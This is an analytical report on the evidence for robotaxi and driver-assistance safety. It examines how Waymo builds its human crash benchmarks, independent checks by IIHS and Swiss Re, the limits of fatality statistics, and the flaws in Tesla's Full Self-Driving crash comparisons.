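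In 2024 this weighting raised the benchmark for injury crashes from 2.97 to 3.84 per million miles (29%) and the one for airbag crashes by 18%. Any step that raises the human crash rate makes the automated system look better by comparison, but this one is well justified because the same streets are dangerous for everybody. Waymo cannot make the same correction for time of day, because the public mileage data are annual averages. People crash more per mile late at night, so if Waymo does an unusually large share of its driving then, its benchmark is too low and the comparison is unfair to Waymo.

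The last step is to adjust for underreporting. Waymo assumes that police miss 32% of human injury crashes, so it multiplies the human injury rate by about 1.47. It does not adjust the rate for airbag deployments, for which it knows of no underreporting estimate, or the rate for serious injuries. Estimates by Blincoe and colleagues suggest that the correction for serious injuries would be small. If police miss 6.3% of such cases, the human rate should be about 7% higher, and the reduction would still be 95%.

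### What the results show

The latest figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo shows its confidence intervals on charts. The intervals below come from a standard Poisson calculation that uses the crash counts implied by Waymo's percentages and treats the human rate as exact.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
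|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |

These intervals account only for chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes. They do not include uncertainty about the benchmark, which for injury crashes is larger than the interval.

In the injury row, Waymo's 0.67 is 82% below the benchmark of 3.77, which assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the benchmark falls to about 2.56 (3.77 × 0.68) and the reduction to about 74%. With the telephone survey's figure of 15% unreported, the benchmark is about 3.0 and the reduction is 78%.

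The adjustment looks bigger when expressed in numbers of crashes. Waymo had about 183 injury crashes where the benchmark predicts 1,024, and it reports the difference as 841 fewer crashes. The adjustment adds about 328 of the 1,024 to account for crashes that police did not record. Without them, the difference is about 513. Waymo (2026) bases a further estimate on the 841 and assumes at least one injured person per crash, which it calls conservative. That assumption may well be cautious, but the 841 depends on a national estimate of underreporting, and Waymo says a confidence interval for that estimate is hard to calculate.

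Some adjustment for underreporting is still justified. The 74% figure is best read as a low estimate because it treats police files as a complete record of human injury crashes, which nobody believes they are. A harsher test would also drop the location weighting. If that weighting still adds 29% to the injury benchmark, as it did in 2024, removing both adjustments leaves a reduction of about 66%. This test is too severe, since it compares taxi driving in dense districts with driving across whole counties, but even then Waymo's injury crash rate is well below the human benchmark.

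Differences between cities point to a weakness in the human injury data. Waymo's injury crash rate is similar in Phoenix (0.56 per million miles) and San Francisco (0.67), but the human benchmark more than triples, from 1.95 to 6.71. The human rate of airbag crashes rises only from 1.32 to 1.93. San Francisco's many pedestrians and cyclists may explain part of this, because a car can injure them without setting off an airbag. Police may also record minor injuries more thoroughly in one city than in the other. Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may vary locally, which a single national underreporting percentage cannot correct for.

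Recording an airbag deployment takes less judgement than recording an injury, and the reductions in deployments are closer together, at 77% in Phoenix and 84% in San Francisco, compared with 71% and 90% for injuries. Injury counts also slightly favour robotaxis, because a robotaxi often travels empty between rides, while a human-driven car always has at least one person in it who can get hurt. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and the overall reduction in deployments is 82%, the same as for injuries.

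Waymo's reduction in injury crashes varies widely by crash type. At intersections, it had 15 injury crashes, compared with the benchmark's prediction of 404. In front-to-rear collisions, it had 88 compared with 169, a 48% reduction, and these now make up nearly half of its injury crashes. Many may involve another driver rear-ending a Waymo, which the software can do little to prevent unless it braked needlessly. The totals do not separate crashes caused by needless braking from the others.

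The reduction in serious injuries is the most striking figure and rests on the fewest events. Waymo (2026) put it at 92% in March 2026, after 170 million miles, and it has since risen to 95%. With 3 crashes in the numerator, a change of that size could easily be due to chance. Deaths alone are too rare to compare. About 36,500 people die on US roads in a year, over roughly 3.2 trillion miles of driving, so human drivers would be expected to have about three deaths over Waymo's distance. Even a record of no deaths would be weak evidence. Waymo publishes no separate result for deaths and says it does not yet have enough miles for one.

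### Which human drivers to compare with

All these percentages use the average for all drivers as the human baseline. Mileage data for narrower groups of drivers are lacking. Waymo also points to precedent, since researchers have long evaluated new safety equipment, such as electronic stability control, by its effect on existing traffic.

Critics think that this sets the bar too low. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) accepts that the numbers look good against the average driver but suggests that they might look less impressive against new cars with modern driver assistance. An insurance-claims study by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo found that reductions in claims were only about two percentage points smaller against recent models than against all cars.

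A baseline of sober, attentive drivers would be harder to construct, but national data give an idea of how much it could matter. Of about 4.5 million non-fatal injuries in 2019, Blincoe and colleagues attribute 378,000 to alcohol and link 1.3 million to crashes involving a distracted driver. Removing both groups, assuming no overlap, would lower the injury benchmark by about 37%, from 3.77 to 2.36 per million miles. Waymo's reduction would then be 72% instead of 82%. Leaving out the underreporting adjustment as well would bring it to about 58%.

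This estimate is crude. It is biased against Waymo because it removes crashes in which a drunk driver hit a sober one, a risk careful drivers still face. It also removes the injuries from drunk and distracted driving but not the miles. However, distraction is hard to detect and may cause more crashes than the data show. A careful driver who takes a robotaxi instead of driving should probably expect a benefit smaller than 82% but still substantial.

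Taxi and ride-hail drivers may be the natural comparison for a robotaxi service, but Waymo says no public source gives both their crashes and their mileage across a wide range of outcomes. Cruise's attempt at a ride-hail baseline, 65 crashes per million miles, shows how much can depend on assumptions when such data come from a private source. Professional drivers could do better or worse than average, because they have more practice but also work long hours and stop often on busy streets.

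Some critics reject human drivers as a standard. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* accepts that "'Safer than humans' is better than nothing" but argues that cities should invest in public transport, citing a researcher's estimate that drivers die at ten times the rate of transit riders. This is a fair point about policy, but it does not show that Waymo's comparison is wrong, because Waymo set out to compare its cars with existing human driving.

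The argument does show a limit of any per-mile rate. According to Streetsblog, Waymo cars spend nearly 15% more time driving around empty than Uber and Lyft cars do. Those extra empty miles add chances for a crash without carrying anyone further. If a Waymo had to cover 15% more miles for each passenger trip, the 82% reduction per mile would be about 79% per trip.

Waymo responds to worries about extra traffic by saying that its service would have to increase total driving by more than 80% before crashes rose overall, but this arithmetic is wrong. If a Waymo mile carries about a fifth of the risk of a human mile, Waymo could drive almost five miles for every human mile it replaced before crashes increased. A Waymo trip that replaces a bus ride or a walk, however, replaces no human driving, so it adds some risk from the first mile. The net effect therefore depends on what passengers would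 have done otherwise, which crash reports don't record.

The results also apply only to the places and conditions in which the data was collected. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have raised two limits, which are that the vehicles drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance and that severe crashes are few. It also reports that critics want more independent evaluations. None of Waymo's current cities has much snow. A reduction measured in Phoenix and San Francisco is weak evidence of a reduction on rural highways in winter, where human crash rates and the software's errors could both differ.

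### Failures without a crash

A robotaxi can fail badly without hitting anything. In early March 2026, a driverless Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, according to a news story carried by thevergetoday.pages.dev. The story adds that such incidents rarely appear in the data Waymo must send the federal government. Another example is the car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after bad advice from a remote agent. Crash records omit such a violation if no vehicle hits a child. Streetsblog makes the same objection to crash studies and also cites cars parked in bike lanes.

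These gaps exist because the SGO counts an event as a crash only if there is an impact. When NHTSA renewed the order in 2026, it declined to require reports of near misses, saying this would add to the reporting burden. Waymo says its figures cover the danger of a vehicle stopping in the road because they include any case in which another car runs into it. The figures do cover that collision risk, but they leave out the delay to an ambulance, fire engine or bus, however long the stop lasts.

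California's new reports on immobilised vehicles will fill part of this gap within the state, but they would not include a robotaxi that blocked an ambulance for two minutes and then moved off by itself.

Most comparable human lapses also go unrecorded. People pass stopped school buses, double-park in bike lanes and fail to make way for ambulances, and these acts are recorded only if a police officer, camera or witness catches them. No agency publishes a rate per mile for robotaxis or human drivers. News coverage can't supply one, because a driverless car with a company's name on it is far more likely to make the news than a motorist who does the same thing. A list of robotaxi incidents is good evidence that these failures happen, but it can't show that they are more common among robotaxis than among human drivers.

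Leaving out these failures probably biases the comparison in different directions, depending on the failure. Omitting stalls in traffic most likely makes robotaxis look better, because a human driver confused by a road closure will usually creep forward, turn round or follow an officer's wave, and seldom sits in the lane until help arrives. A software fault can also affect many cars at once, and may recur across the fleet until the company fixes it. The direction of the bias is unknown for passing school buses, because nobody has counted how often human drivers do it on the same streets.

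## Independent checks: recoded crash reports and insurance claims

Waymo's staff chose the outcomes in its comparison, applied the exclusions and built the human benchmark. Outside researchers have since recoded the same federal crash reports using their own rules, and the reinsurer Swiss Re has compared insurance claims. Waymo keeps a large advantage in both checks, but each relies on information Waymo supplied, such as its mileage or its descriptions of crashes.

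### The reasonable-person test

The most thorough outside study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 reports that companies filed under the SGO between July 2021 and December 2024. Many were duplicates, partly because Cruise and its owner General Motors both reported every Cruise crash, and removing them left 977 incidents. The researchers then dropped 239 that occurred off public roads or while a human was driving, or that were not really crashes, such as a car-park barrier coming down on a car. They dropped two more because the narratives were too incomplete to judge, which left 736.

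For each of these crashes, the researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to police if the car had no expensive sensors and did not belong to a well-known company. An airbag deployment always counted as reportable. A complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene usually did not. Agreement between two of the three researchers decided a case, and they settled the rest by discussion. They judged 80 crashes reportable and 79 possibly reportable, and kept both groups, which made up 22% of the total. Of those 159 crashes, 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver.

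Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%), and its rate of crashes with a non-fatal injury was 81% lower (68% to 89%).

Teoh and colleagues leave the police count alone and cut the robotaxi count down to the crashes police would probably have heard about, whereas Waymo raises the human rate to allow for unreported crashes. Their method avoids any national estimate of underreporting, but it depends heavily on the researchers' judgement, because they discarded most of the reports. The 736 crashes included 372 with a driverless Waymo. Waymo's rate would be 88% below the human rate if only the 25 clearly reportable ones counted, and 83% above it if all 372 did.

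Neither extreme is a fair comparison, but they show how much the result depends on the coding. Waymo would have needed about 203 reportable crashes to match the human rate. That would mean the researchers had wrongly discarded 139 of the 308 crashes they set aside, or 45%.

Teoh and colleagues' own check suggests a much smaller error. Across all companies, the federal data show police involvement in 16% of the crashes they judged not reportable, 42% of the possible ones and 68% of the clear ones. They take this as a sign that, if anything, they kept too many crashes. But they discarded so many that 16% of them is a substantial number. The percentages imply police involvement in about 180 crashes, more than the 159 they kept. If Waymo's count rose in proportion, the reduction would be 64%. Even that figure may be too low, since police might attend a robotaxi crash that they would ignore if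 it involved two ordinary cars.

Jang had a language model apply a written version of the same test and got a similar result. The model classified 26.8% of crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% in the IIHS study, which would bring Waymo's reduction to about 61%. However, the model changed its label in 18% of trials in which Jang altered only details the model had been instructed to ignore. Still, three methods of deciding which crashes count put the reduction between 61% and 68%.

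### Differences between cities

The study gives no confidence intervals for individual cities. Those below are approximate, and treat the human rate as exact.

| Urban area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Difference | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 131 | 76% fewer | 66–84% fewer |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 38 | 35% fewer | 4–58% fewer |
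| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 21 | 71% fewer | 37–89% fewer |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 1.9 | 4% more | 87% fewer to 3.7 times as many |

The Austin result is uninformative, since one crash more or less would change it completely. In San Francisco, the human figures cover the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars stayed roughly within the city, where traffic is denser. That makes the human baseline too low for the streets Waymo used.

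Uneven police records probably add to this. In the San Francisco area, 53% of the human crashes in police files involved an injury or death, compared with 29% in Phoenix. This is probably because more minor crashes are missing from the San Francisco files, rather than because crashes there are that much worse. One likely reason is that California requires drivers to report damage only above $1,000, while Arizona's threshold was $300 during the study. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's reduction is similar in San Francisco (76%) and Phoenix (81%), although these figures are based on only 5 and 7 Waymo crashes.

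The study also bears on Elish's suspicion that robotaxis brake oddly and the drivers who hit them from behind get blamed. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymos 40% less often than they rear-ended human drivers, though the interval around that estimate just includes no difference. This gives no sign that Waymos are rear-ended much more often, at least in crashes serious enough to report. But the researchers excluded about 80% of all front-to-rear crashes as too minor, and needless braking could well cause mostly minor crashes.

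This check was only partly independent. Waymo supplied the mileage, nearly all the narratives had redactions, and some were blacked out completely. Teoh and Kidd had also written the RAVE checklist with Waymo researchers. But Waymo did not decide which of its crashes counted, and that decision was the step most open to doubt.

### What the crash reports leave out

Teoh and colleagues concluded that reading narratives by hand cannot keep up with growing fleets. Jang's use of a language model is one way to address this. Jang also avoided the need for mileage data by asking only whether the crashes that happened were of the same types that people have, so the study could include every operator that files reports. It compared 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported human crashes, though most of the analysis used only the subset without a driver on board.

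The results could depend on which minor crashes are left out, so Jang repeated the analysis under twelve combinations of definitions and accepted only differences that appeared in all of them. Two differences met this test. Driverless cars had a smaller share of crashes in which a vehicle turns across another's path, and a smaller share of single-vehicle crashes. The single-vehicle share was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share under the main definition of driverless. This result is the more secure of the two because it can be checked against the federal form's code for hitting a fixed object. That check showed that the model had overcounted such crashes, so the true gap is probably wider. The turning result depends more on the model. When Jang used the coded vehicle movements instead and reweighted the human crashes to match robotaxi conditions, the analysis could no longer rule out equal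 shares.

Shares cannot show who crashes more often. They do agree with the IIHS rates, in which Waymo had 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes per mile.

Some apparent differences between robotaxis and human drivers came from the records themselves. Researchers often treat a tow as a sign of a serious crash. This makes robotaxis look worse, since a company may tow one simply because it can no longer drive itself, for instance after a knock to a sensor. In 791 of the 2,450 crashes reported from 2021 to 2026, only the automated vehicle was towed, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was. If any tow counts as serious, reversing crashes make up 10.3 times as large a share of serious crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. If only a tow of the other vehicle counts, no reversing crashes are classed as serious.

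Empty cars lower the injury rate for driverless crashes because they have nobody inside to be hurt. Among the more serious crashes, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving a driverless car and 66% of those involving a human driver. About half the driverless cars were empty. When the driverless car was occupied, someone was hurt in 44% of crashes, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. This adjustment is rough because occupied trips may also differ from empty ones in route, time and speed.

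In the IIHS figures, an injury occurred or was possible in 6 of the 31 reportable crashes with an empty Waymo and 15 of the 33 with an occupied one. If the occupied group's rate applied to all 64 crashes, the 81% reduction in injury crashes would fall to about 74%. This correction makes sense for estimating a passenger's risk, but not for measuring injuries per mile, since having fewer people in cars does reduce those.

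Operators' narratives also omit facts that they enter elsewhere on the form. Jang counted crashes that the model had labelled not reportable even though a coded field recorded an injury, an airbag or a police agency. Jang then checked whether the narrative mentioned what the field recorded.

| Recorded in a coded field | Crashes | Labelled not reportable, with no mention in the narrative |
|---|---|---|
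| Injury | 241 | 7.5% |
| Airbag deployment | 112 | 17.9% |
| Police agency | 512 | 46.3% |

The true omission rates could be higher, because a narrative that leaves out the airbag but mentions an ambulance would still have passed the test. Operators may omit details from the narrative because they have already entered them in the coded fields. Relying on the narratives alone undercounts reportable robotaxi crashes and makes robotaxis look safer than they are. The IIHS study avoided part of this problem by also taking airbag deployments from the coded fields.

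### Insurance claims

In a liability claim, someone who has suffered damage or injury holds another driver responsible and asks that driver's insurer to pay. The insurer investigates, then pays, negotiates or refuses. Claims are a useful check because the injured party has a financial reason to file whether or not the crash meets federal reporting thresholds. They also include some crashes that nobody reported to police.

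Swiss Re's first study with Waymo covered 3.8 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Phoenix and found no bodily injury claims at all, according to Waymo (2023). A later one covered 25.3 million miles and compared Waymo both with all human-driven cars and with recent models that have modern driver assistance. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, gives its results:

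| Type of claim | Waymo claims | Reduction against all cars | Reduction against recent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 88% | 86% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 92% | 90% |

The percentages imply that human drivers of all cars would have had about 75 property claims and 25 injury claims over the same distance. Because Waymo had so few claims, the true reductions could be anywhere from about 77% to 95% for property claims and 71% to 99% for injury claims.

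Claims data can also be biased. They count crashes for which somebody holds the driver responsible, so if a Waymo stops for no reason and is hit from behind, the claim may be made against the other driver, which would favour Waymo. Waymo's cameras probably also help it in disputes, because human drivers seldom have such good evidence against a weak claim. On the other hand, people may be more willing to claim against a large company than against an individual. People can also take months or years to file injury claims. Unless the analyst allows for this delay, it would favour a fast-growing fleet, whose miles are mostly recent.

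The work is also not fully separate from Waymo. Waymo published the larger study, and Trent Victor, the company's director of safety research, co-wrote it. Swiss Re's involvement makes the human baseline more credible than if Waymo had built it alone, but outsiders cannot check the underlying insurance claims as they can federal crash reports.

### Why deaths remain hard to compare

Deaths are the outcome people care about most, and neither crash reports nor claims can yet settle whether robotaxis cause fewer of them. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how much driving it would take. In the simplest case, a fleet has driven some number of miles, *n*, without a death. If it were exactly as dangerous as human driving, at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the probability of such a clean record would be:

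(1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ

The probability falls to 5% at about 275 million miles, the figure reported in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. If a fleet drove that far with no deaths, we could be 95% confident that it was at least as safe as the human average.

A single death is enough to fail this test, and finer comparisons need far more driving. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles. RAND calculated that 100 cars driving day and night would need about 400 years to cover that distance. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to an engineers' mailing list objected that a company can use more than 100 cars. That is right, but covering the distance would still take some 40 years at Waymo's recent pace of about 4 million miles a week. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates rely on a bell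 curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes, and proposes a method for records of zero to ten fatal crashes.

The mileage needed also depends on how much safer the robotaxis are, because a large difference can be detected in fewer miles than a small one. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, has estimated that a clear comparison would be possible at around 2 billion miles, more than seven times Waymo's total by June 2026.

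There have been too few deaths so far to support a firm conclusion. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) cites a calculation by Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at Berkeley. Waymo had been involved in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, or one per 64 million, although it was not directly responsible for either. Americans drive about 80 million miles for every death, so Waymo looks worse than the average driver by this measure.

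But this calculation compares deaths with vehicles involved in fatal crashes. A crash that kills one person and involves three cars counts as one death but three involvements. The IIHS data allow a fairer comparison. Human drivers in Waymo's areas were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or once every 45 million miles. At that rate, 127 million miles would bring about 2.8 involvements, so Waymo's two were slightly fewer than expected. With numbers this small, Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from 91% below the human rate to 2.6 times the human rate.

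CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a man died in Dallas in August 2026 after a car knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. A count of deaths in crashes involving Waymos would include his, whether or not the Waymo could have avoided hitting him.

### Whether the evidence justifies rapid expansion

In December 2025 the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin argued in the New York Times that Waymo's results were already good enough to act on. Medical researchers sometimes end a trial early because the treatment works so well that keeping other patients on a placebo would be unethical. Slotkin saw the same situation on the roads, where more than 39,000 Americans had died in a year. He relied on Waymo's data, which showed 91% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse over nearly 100 million miles, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars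 Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*.

The comparison with a trial is imperfect. A well-run trial assigns patients at random, sets its stopping rules in advance and has an independent committee watch the results, while Waymo chooses where its cars drive and publishes its own figures. Trials that stop early because the results look good also tend to exaggerate the benefit. These problems would be enough to dismiss a 10% improvement, but they matter much less for a reduction above 60% that outside researchers have largely reproduced. The harder problem is that a successful trial supports only the drug it tested, so Waymo's record is no evidence about Tesla or Zoox, which have published too little to judge.

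The security expert Bruce Schneier found the essay so favourable that it sounded "like it was paid for by Waymo". His *AI vs. Human Drivers* set it beside the opposite analogy from a writer with a forthcoming book on automated driving, who wrote that a drug trial with as many deaths would surely have been halted. Schneier called both arguments compelling, but the second is weaker. Trials stop for harm when patients taking the drug do worse than those who aren't, so a death count means little until it is compared with the number of deaths human drivers would have caused. The drug analogy is stronger on consent, because pedestrians, unlike trial patients, have not agreed to take part.

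Zipper, a transport policy specialist at MIT, replied to Slotkin and other enthusiasts in January 2026. One of Zipper's main sources was Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's transport technology centre and had not yet seen an unbiased, transparent analysis of robotaxi safety. Waymo pointed to the crash and location data it publishes. The IIHS study, published six months later, addresses much of Liu's complaint. In light of that study, Zipper's title is too pessimistic about Waymo's ordinary crashes on city streets.

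Liu also objected that Waymo drives mostly on streets with limits of 35 mph or less. The IIHS study left out freeways for both Waymo and human drivers, but the remaining roads still differed. Nearly half of Waymo's reportable crashes happened where the limit was 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Slow city streets may have more crashes per mile but milder ones, so this difference could make Waymo look worse on total crashes and better on injuries.

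Koopman told Zipper that a bad software update could make the cars dangerous overnight, and suggested that companies restart their mileage count after each major update. Waymo replied that it rigorously tests every major update. Koopman's concern is reasonable because an average over several years can hide a recent decline in safety, but with a strict restart, no fleet would ever collect enough miles to judge. Publishing results by software version would be more practical.

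Zipper's last two arguments would apply even if robotaxis were clearly safer per mile. The first is that cheap, pleasant rides could increase traffic. If robotaxis were 20% safer and total driving grew by 30%, crashes would rise by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). That example assumes only a small safety advantage, and with a reduction as large as the one IIHS found, traffic could grow far more before crashes increased. Zipper also argues that speed limiters, traffic cameras and safer streets would save lives sooner and more cheaply. This is a reason not to rely on robotaxis alone, and Slotkin's side accepts it.

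In May 2026 Slotkin and the cardiologist Eric Topol published an open letter with 18 other clinicians, covered in Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026). The letter asks states and cities to remove unwarranted barriers and allow deployment where the data support it. Its main evidence is a study by Waymo employees, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles. Slotkin says that neither organiser is paid for this advocacy or has a financial interest in a company that makes automated vehicles. The letter also asks for standard federal reporting by all companies that make these vehicles, so that others can be judged as Waymo has been.

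David Harkey, the president of IIHS, similarly says that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but that current data collection could not monitor a large expansion. The evidence supports letting Waymo grow on city streets like those it already uses. It is much thinner for new places, because a city that Waymo has just entered has no Waymo crash history. Even for the four cities with an established Waymo record, Jang's insurance pricing model gave each city's own crash history a weight of only 12% to 46% and based the rest of the estimate on data pooled across cities.

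## Tesla's telemetry figures for Full Self-Driving

Tesla keeps the crash data behind its safety figures secret, so outside researchers have not been able to check those figures as they checked Waymo's. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that a human driver must supervise. Tesla receives crash data from its cars by telemetry, decides which crashes count and publishes only summary rates.

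Tesla's leaders have used those rates to claim large safety gains. In July 2025 the finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, told investors that a car on FSD was "10x safer". The board chair, Robyn Denholm, repeated the figure in November, at the meeting where shareholders approved a pay package worth up to $1 trillion for the chief executive, Elon Musk. At the same meeting, Musk showed a chart with the claim "85% less crashes", according to Reuters, which investigated the figures in May 2026.

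The 85% is another way of stating Tesla's claim that FSD has seven times fewer major collisions. Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025) gives the underlying figures as 715 major collisions in more than 3.6 billion North American miles, or one per 5.1 million miles, against a US average of one per 699,000. The critical newsletter Motorhead reported in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026) that Tesla was claiming nine times fewer by November 2026.

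Tesla also estimates that universal use of FSD could save more than 32,000 lives and prevent 1.9 million injuries a year in the US, according to Tesla North's *Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026). Those lives are over 80% of all US road deaths, so Tesla appears to have applied its headline percentage to every death. Researchers told Reuters that the estimate assumes a Tesla would replace every vehicle, including freight trucks and motorcycles, and be at least seven times safer than whatever it replaced. Tesla publishes no death rate for FSD that could support this.

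Tesla also sent its figures to European regulators. According to Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026), Tesla sent the Dutch regulator, RDW, a link to its safety report in a November 2024 letter. RDW approved FSD in April 2026, and a Tesla policy manager soon emailed Swedish regulators a presentation that included the sevenfold claim and the figure of 32,000 lives. RDW said it does not rely on external statistics, and a Swedish official said that aggregate claims alone would not decide the matter. A Greek regulator, however, cited data "from the other side of the Atlantic" when explaining plans to approve FSD. The Greek transport ministry would not say whether the data came from Tesla.

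### How Tesla calculates the US average

Tesla counts a crash as a major collision when it sets off the Tesla's airbags or other single-use restraints, according to *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*. For the national figure, Tesla divides the miles driven by all US vehicles by the number of vehicles in a different set of crashes, taken from NHTSA's Crash Investigation Sampling System. That system samples police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed a tow. Tesla says it chose this source because one alternative consists mostly of crashes with only property damage and the other covers only deaths.

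The two counts still include different crashes. If two cars collide, no airbag deploys, and one car is towed away, the national figure counts two crashed vehicles. Tesla's count would not include the crash even if one of the cars had been a Tesla on FSD. The federal sample also records airbag deployments, so Tesla could have used the same criterion for both counts.

For Reuters, Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, corrected for the mismatched crashes in Tesla's comparison, and two other researchers checked his calculation. The correction reduced Tesla's claimed tenfold advantage to about threefold. That older claim covered both FSD and Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system for highways. In November 2025 Tesla dropped Autopilot from the calculation, which lowered the claimed advantage to sevenfold, but it still compared mismatched crashes. If the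 same correction applies, the sevenfold advantage falls to a little more than twofold.

Tesla has even less national data to work with for minor collisions. It estimates the "US average" by taking the ratio of minor to major collisions among manually driven Teslas and applying it to the national rate of major collisions. The estimate therefore depends on Tesla's own fleet and is not based on any national record of minor collisions.

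A few of Tesla's choices make Full Self-Driving look worse in the comparison. For the human crash rate, Tesla uses the mileage of all vehicles, including trucks and motorcycles, but counts crashes only if a passenger vehicle needed a tow. This makes the rate look a little lower than it is. Tesla also doesn't adjust for underreporting, which has the same effect, though police probably learn of most crashes that need a tow. Tesla's own count may include some crashes too mild to trigger an airbag, because other restraints can fire first. These choices are unlikely to offset a factor of three.

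### Newer cars and easier roads

The average Tesla is 4.1 years old, compared with 12.8 years for the average US vehicle. Newer cars of most makes have automatic emergency braking and blind-spot warnings, which prevent crashes whether or not FSD is on. Tesla's figures from early 2026, which Basenor's *Tesla FSD Safety Data* reproduces, give an idea of how much of the headline figure is unrelated to FSD.

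| Driving mode | Miles per major collision | Compared with Tesla's US average |
|---|---|---|
| FSD (Supervised) | 5.30 million | 8 times as far |
| Manual, with active safety features | 2.18 million | 3.3 times as far |
| Manual, without them | 0.86 million | 1.3 times as far |

A Tesla driven by a person with its safety features on already scores 3.3, and FSD's score of eight is about 2.4 times that. The 3.3 also reflects the mismatch between airbag and tow-away crashes. Dividing it by Benedetti's factor of about three leaves manually driven Teslas close to the national average. That would be a poor result for such new cars, but it fits the insurance records that Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, describes as "nothing special". The last row of the table doesn't show how a modern Tesla would perform with its safety features off, because it covers only cars built before 2014.

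Road type also matters, since people use FSD mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. In November 2025 Tesla put the US average at one major collision per 1.5 million miles on highways and one per 505,000 elsewhere. Given the overall average of one per 699,000, about 42% of miles would be on highways. The share for FSD was 64%, according to Motorhead's reading of Tesla's reports. With FSD's mix of roads, the US average would be one collision per 880,000 miles, and FSD's advantage would shrink from sevenfold to 5.8-fold before any correction for airbags or vehicle age.

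This correction is rough because Tesla has no national figures for the split between highways and other roads, so it used the split from its own manually driven fleet. Koopman adds that Tesla's definition of a highway is unclear, which matters because some rural state highways are several times deadlier than interstates.

Telemetry adds a smaller bias, concentrated in the worst crashes. If an impact destroys the car's communication equipment, Tesla may never receive the data, whereas police will almost certainly record the crash. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes in which Tesla said it received no data. A few missing cases would barely change a total of 715 major collisions but could badly distort a count of deaths.

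### Tesla's comparison within its own fleet

Tesla answers these criticisms by saying that the national average is secondary. It calls the comparison with manually driven Teslas "the most direct and statistically valid", because the cars come from one fleet and report crashes through the same telemetry. This is a good defence against several objections, since both figures cover the same kind of crash in cars of similar age. Crashes that go uncounted because telemetry was lost also mostly cancel out, unless FSD's crashes destroy the equipment more often than other crashes do.

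Koopman compared Tesla's highway figures from November 2025, which were 8.9 million miles per major collision with FSD and 5 million for manual driving with active safety features. In this comparison, FSD drove 1.8 times as many miles per major collision, a much smaller advantage than the 5.9 times found in the comparison with the US average.

Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reports 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion FSD miles and more than 16,000 in about 35 billion manual miles on all roads combined. The manual collision rate per mile is 2.4 times the FSD rate, but the mix of roads inflates this ratio. Tesla has since published the North American results for 2025 by road type. EVwire gives the reductions with FSD as 44.7% on highways, 68.8% on arterial roads, 49.6% on urban roads and 40.3% on local streets, which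 correspond to ratios of 1.8, 3.2, 2.0 and 1.7.

The attribution window still biases the figures. Tesla counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of the impact, while NHTSA's order uses 30 seconds. Tesla says five seconds allows for the time a driver needs to recognise a hazard and take control. Koopman replies that drivers can take much longer in an unexpected situation. A longer window would also count some crashes unrelated to FSD, so neither number is obviously right.

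If Tesla counts crashes outside the window as manual driving, the short window lowers FSD's crash count and raises the manual count. Reclassifying 100 manual crashes as FSD crashes would reduce the ratio from 2.4 to about 2.2. Removing FSD's advantage would require reclassifying about 1,050 crashes, more than the 830 Tesla now attributes to FSD, so the window alone is very unlikely to explain the result.

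Drivers' choices about when to use FSD could explain much more. Reuters cites research showing that motorists often avoid driver assistance in complicated traffic where it feels unsafe, and Koopman mentions reports that FSD turns itself off in sun glare. Those difficult miles, and any crashes on them, then count as manual driving. People who pay for FSD may also be more careful drivers, or live where roads are better.

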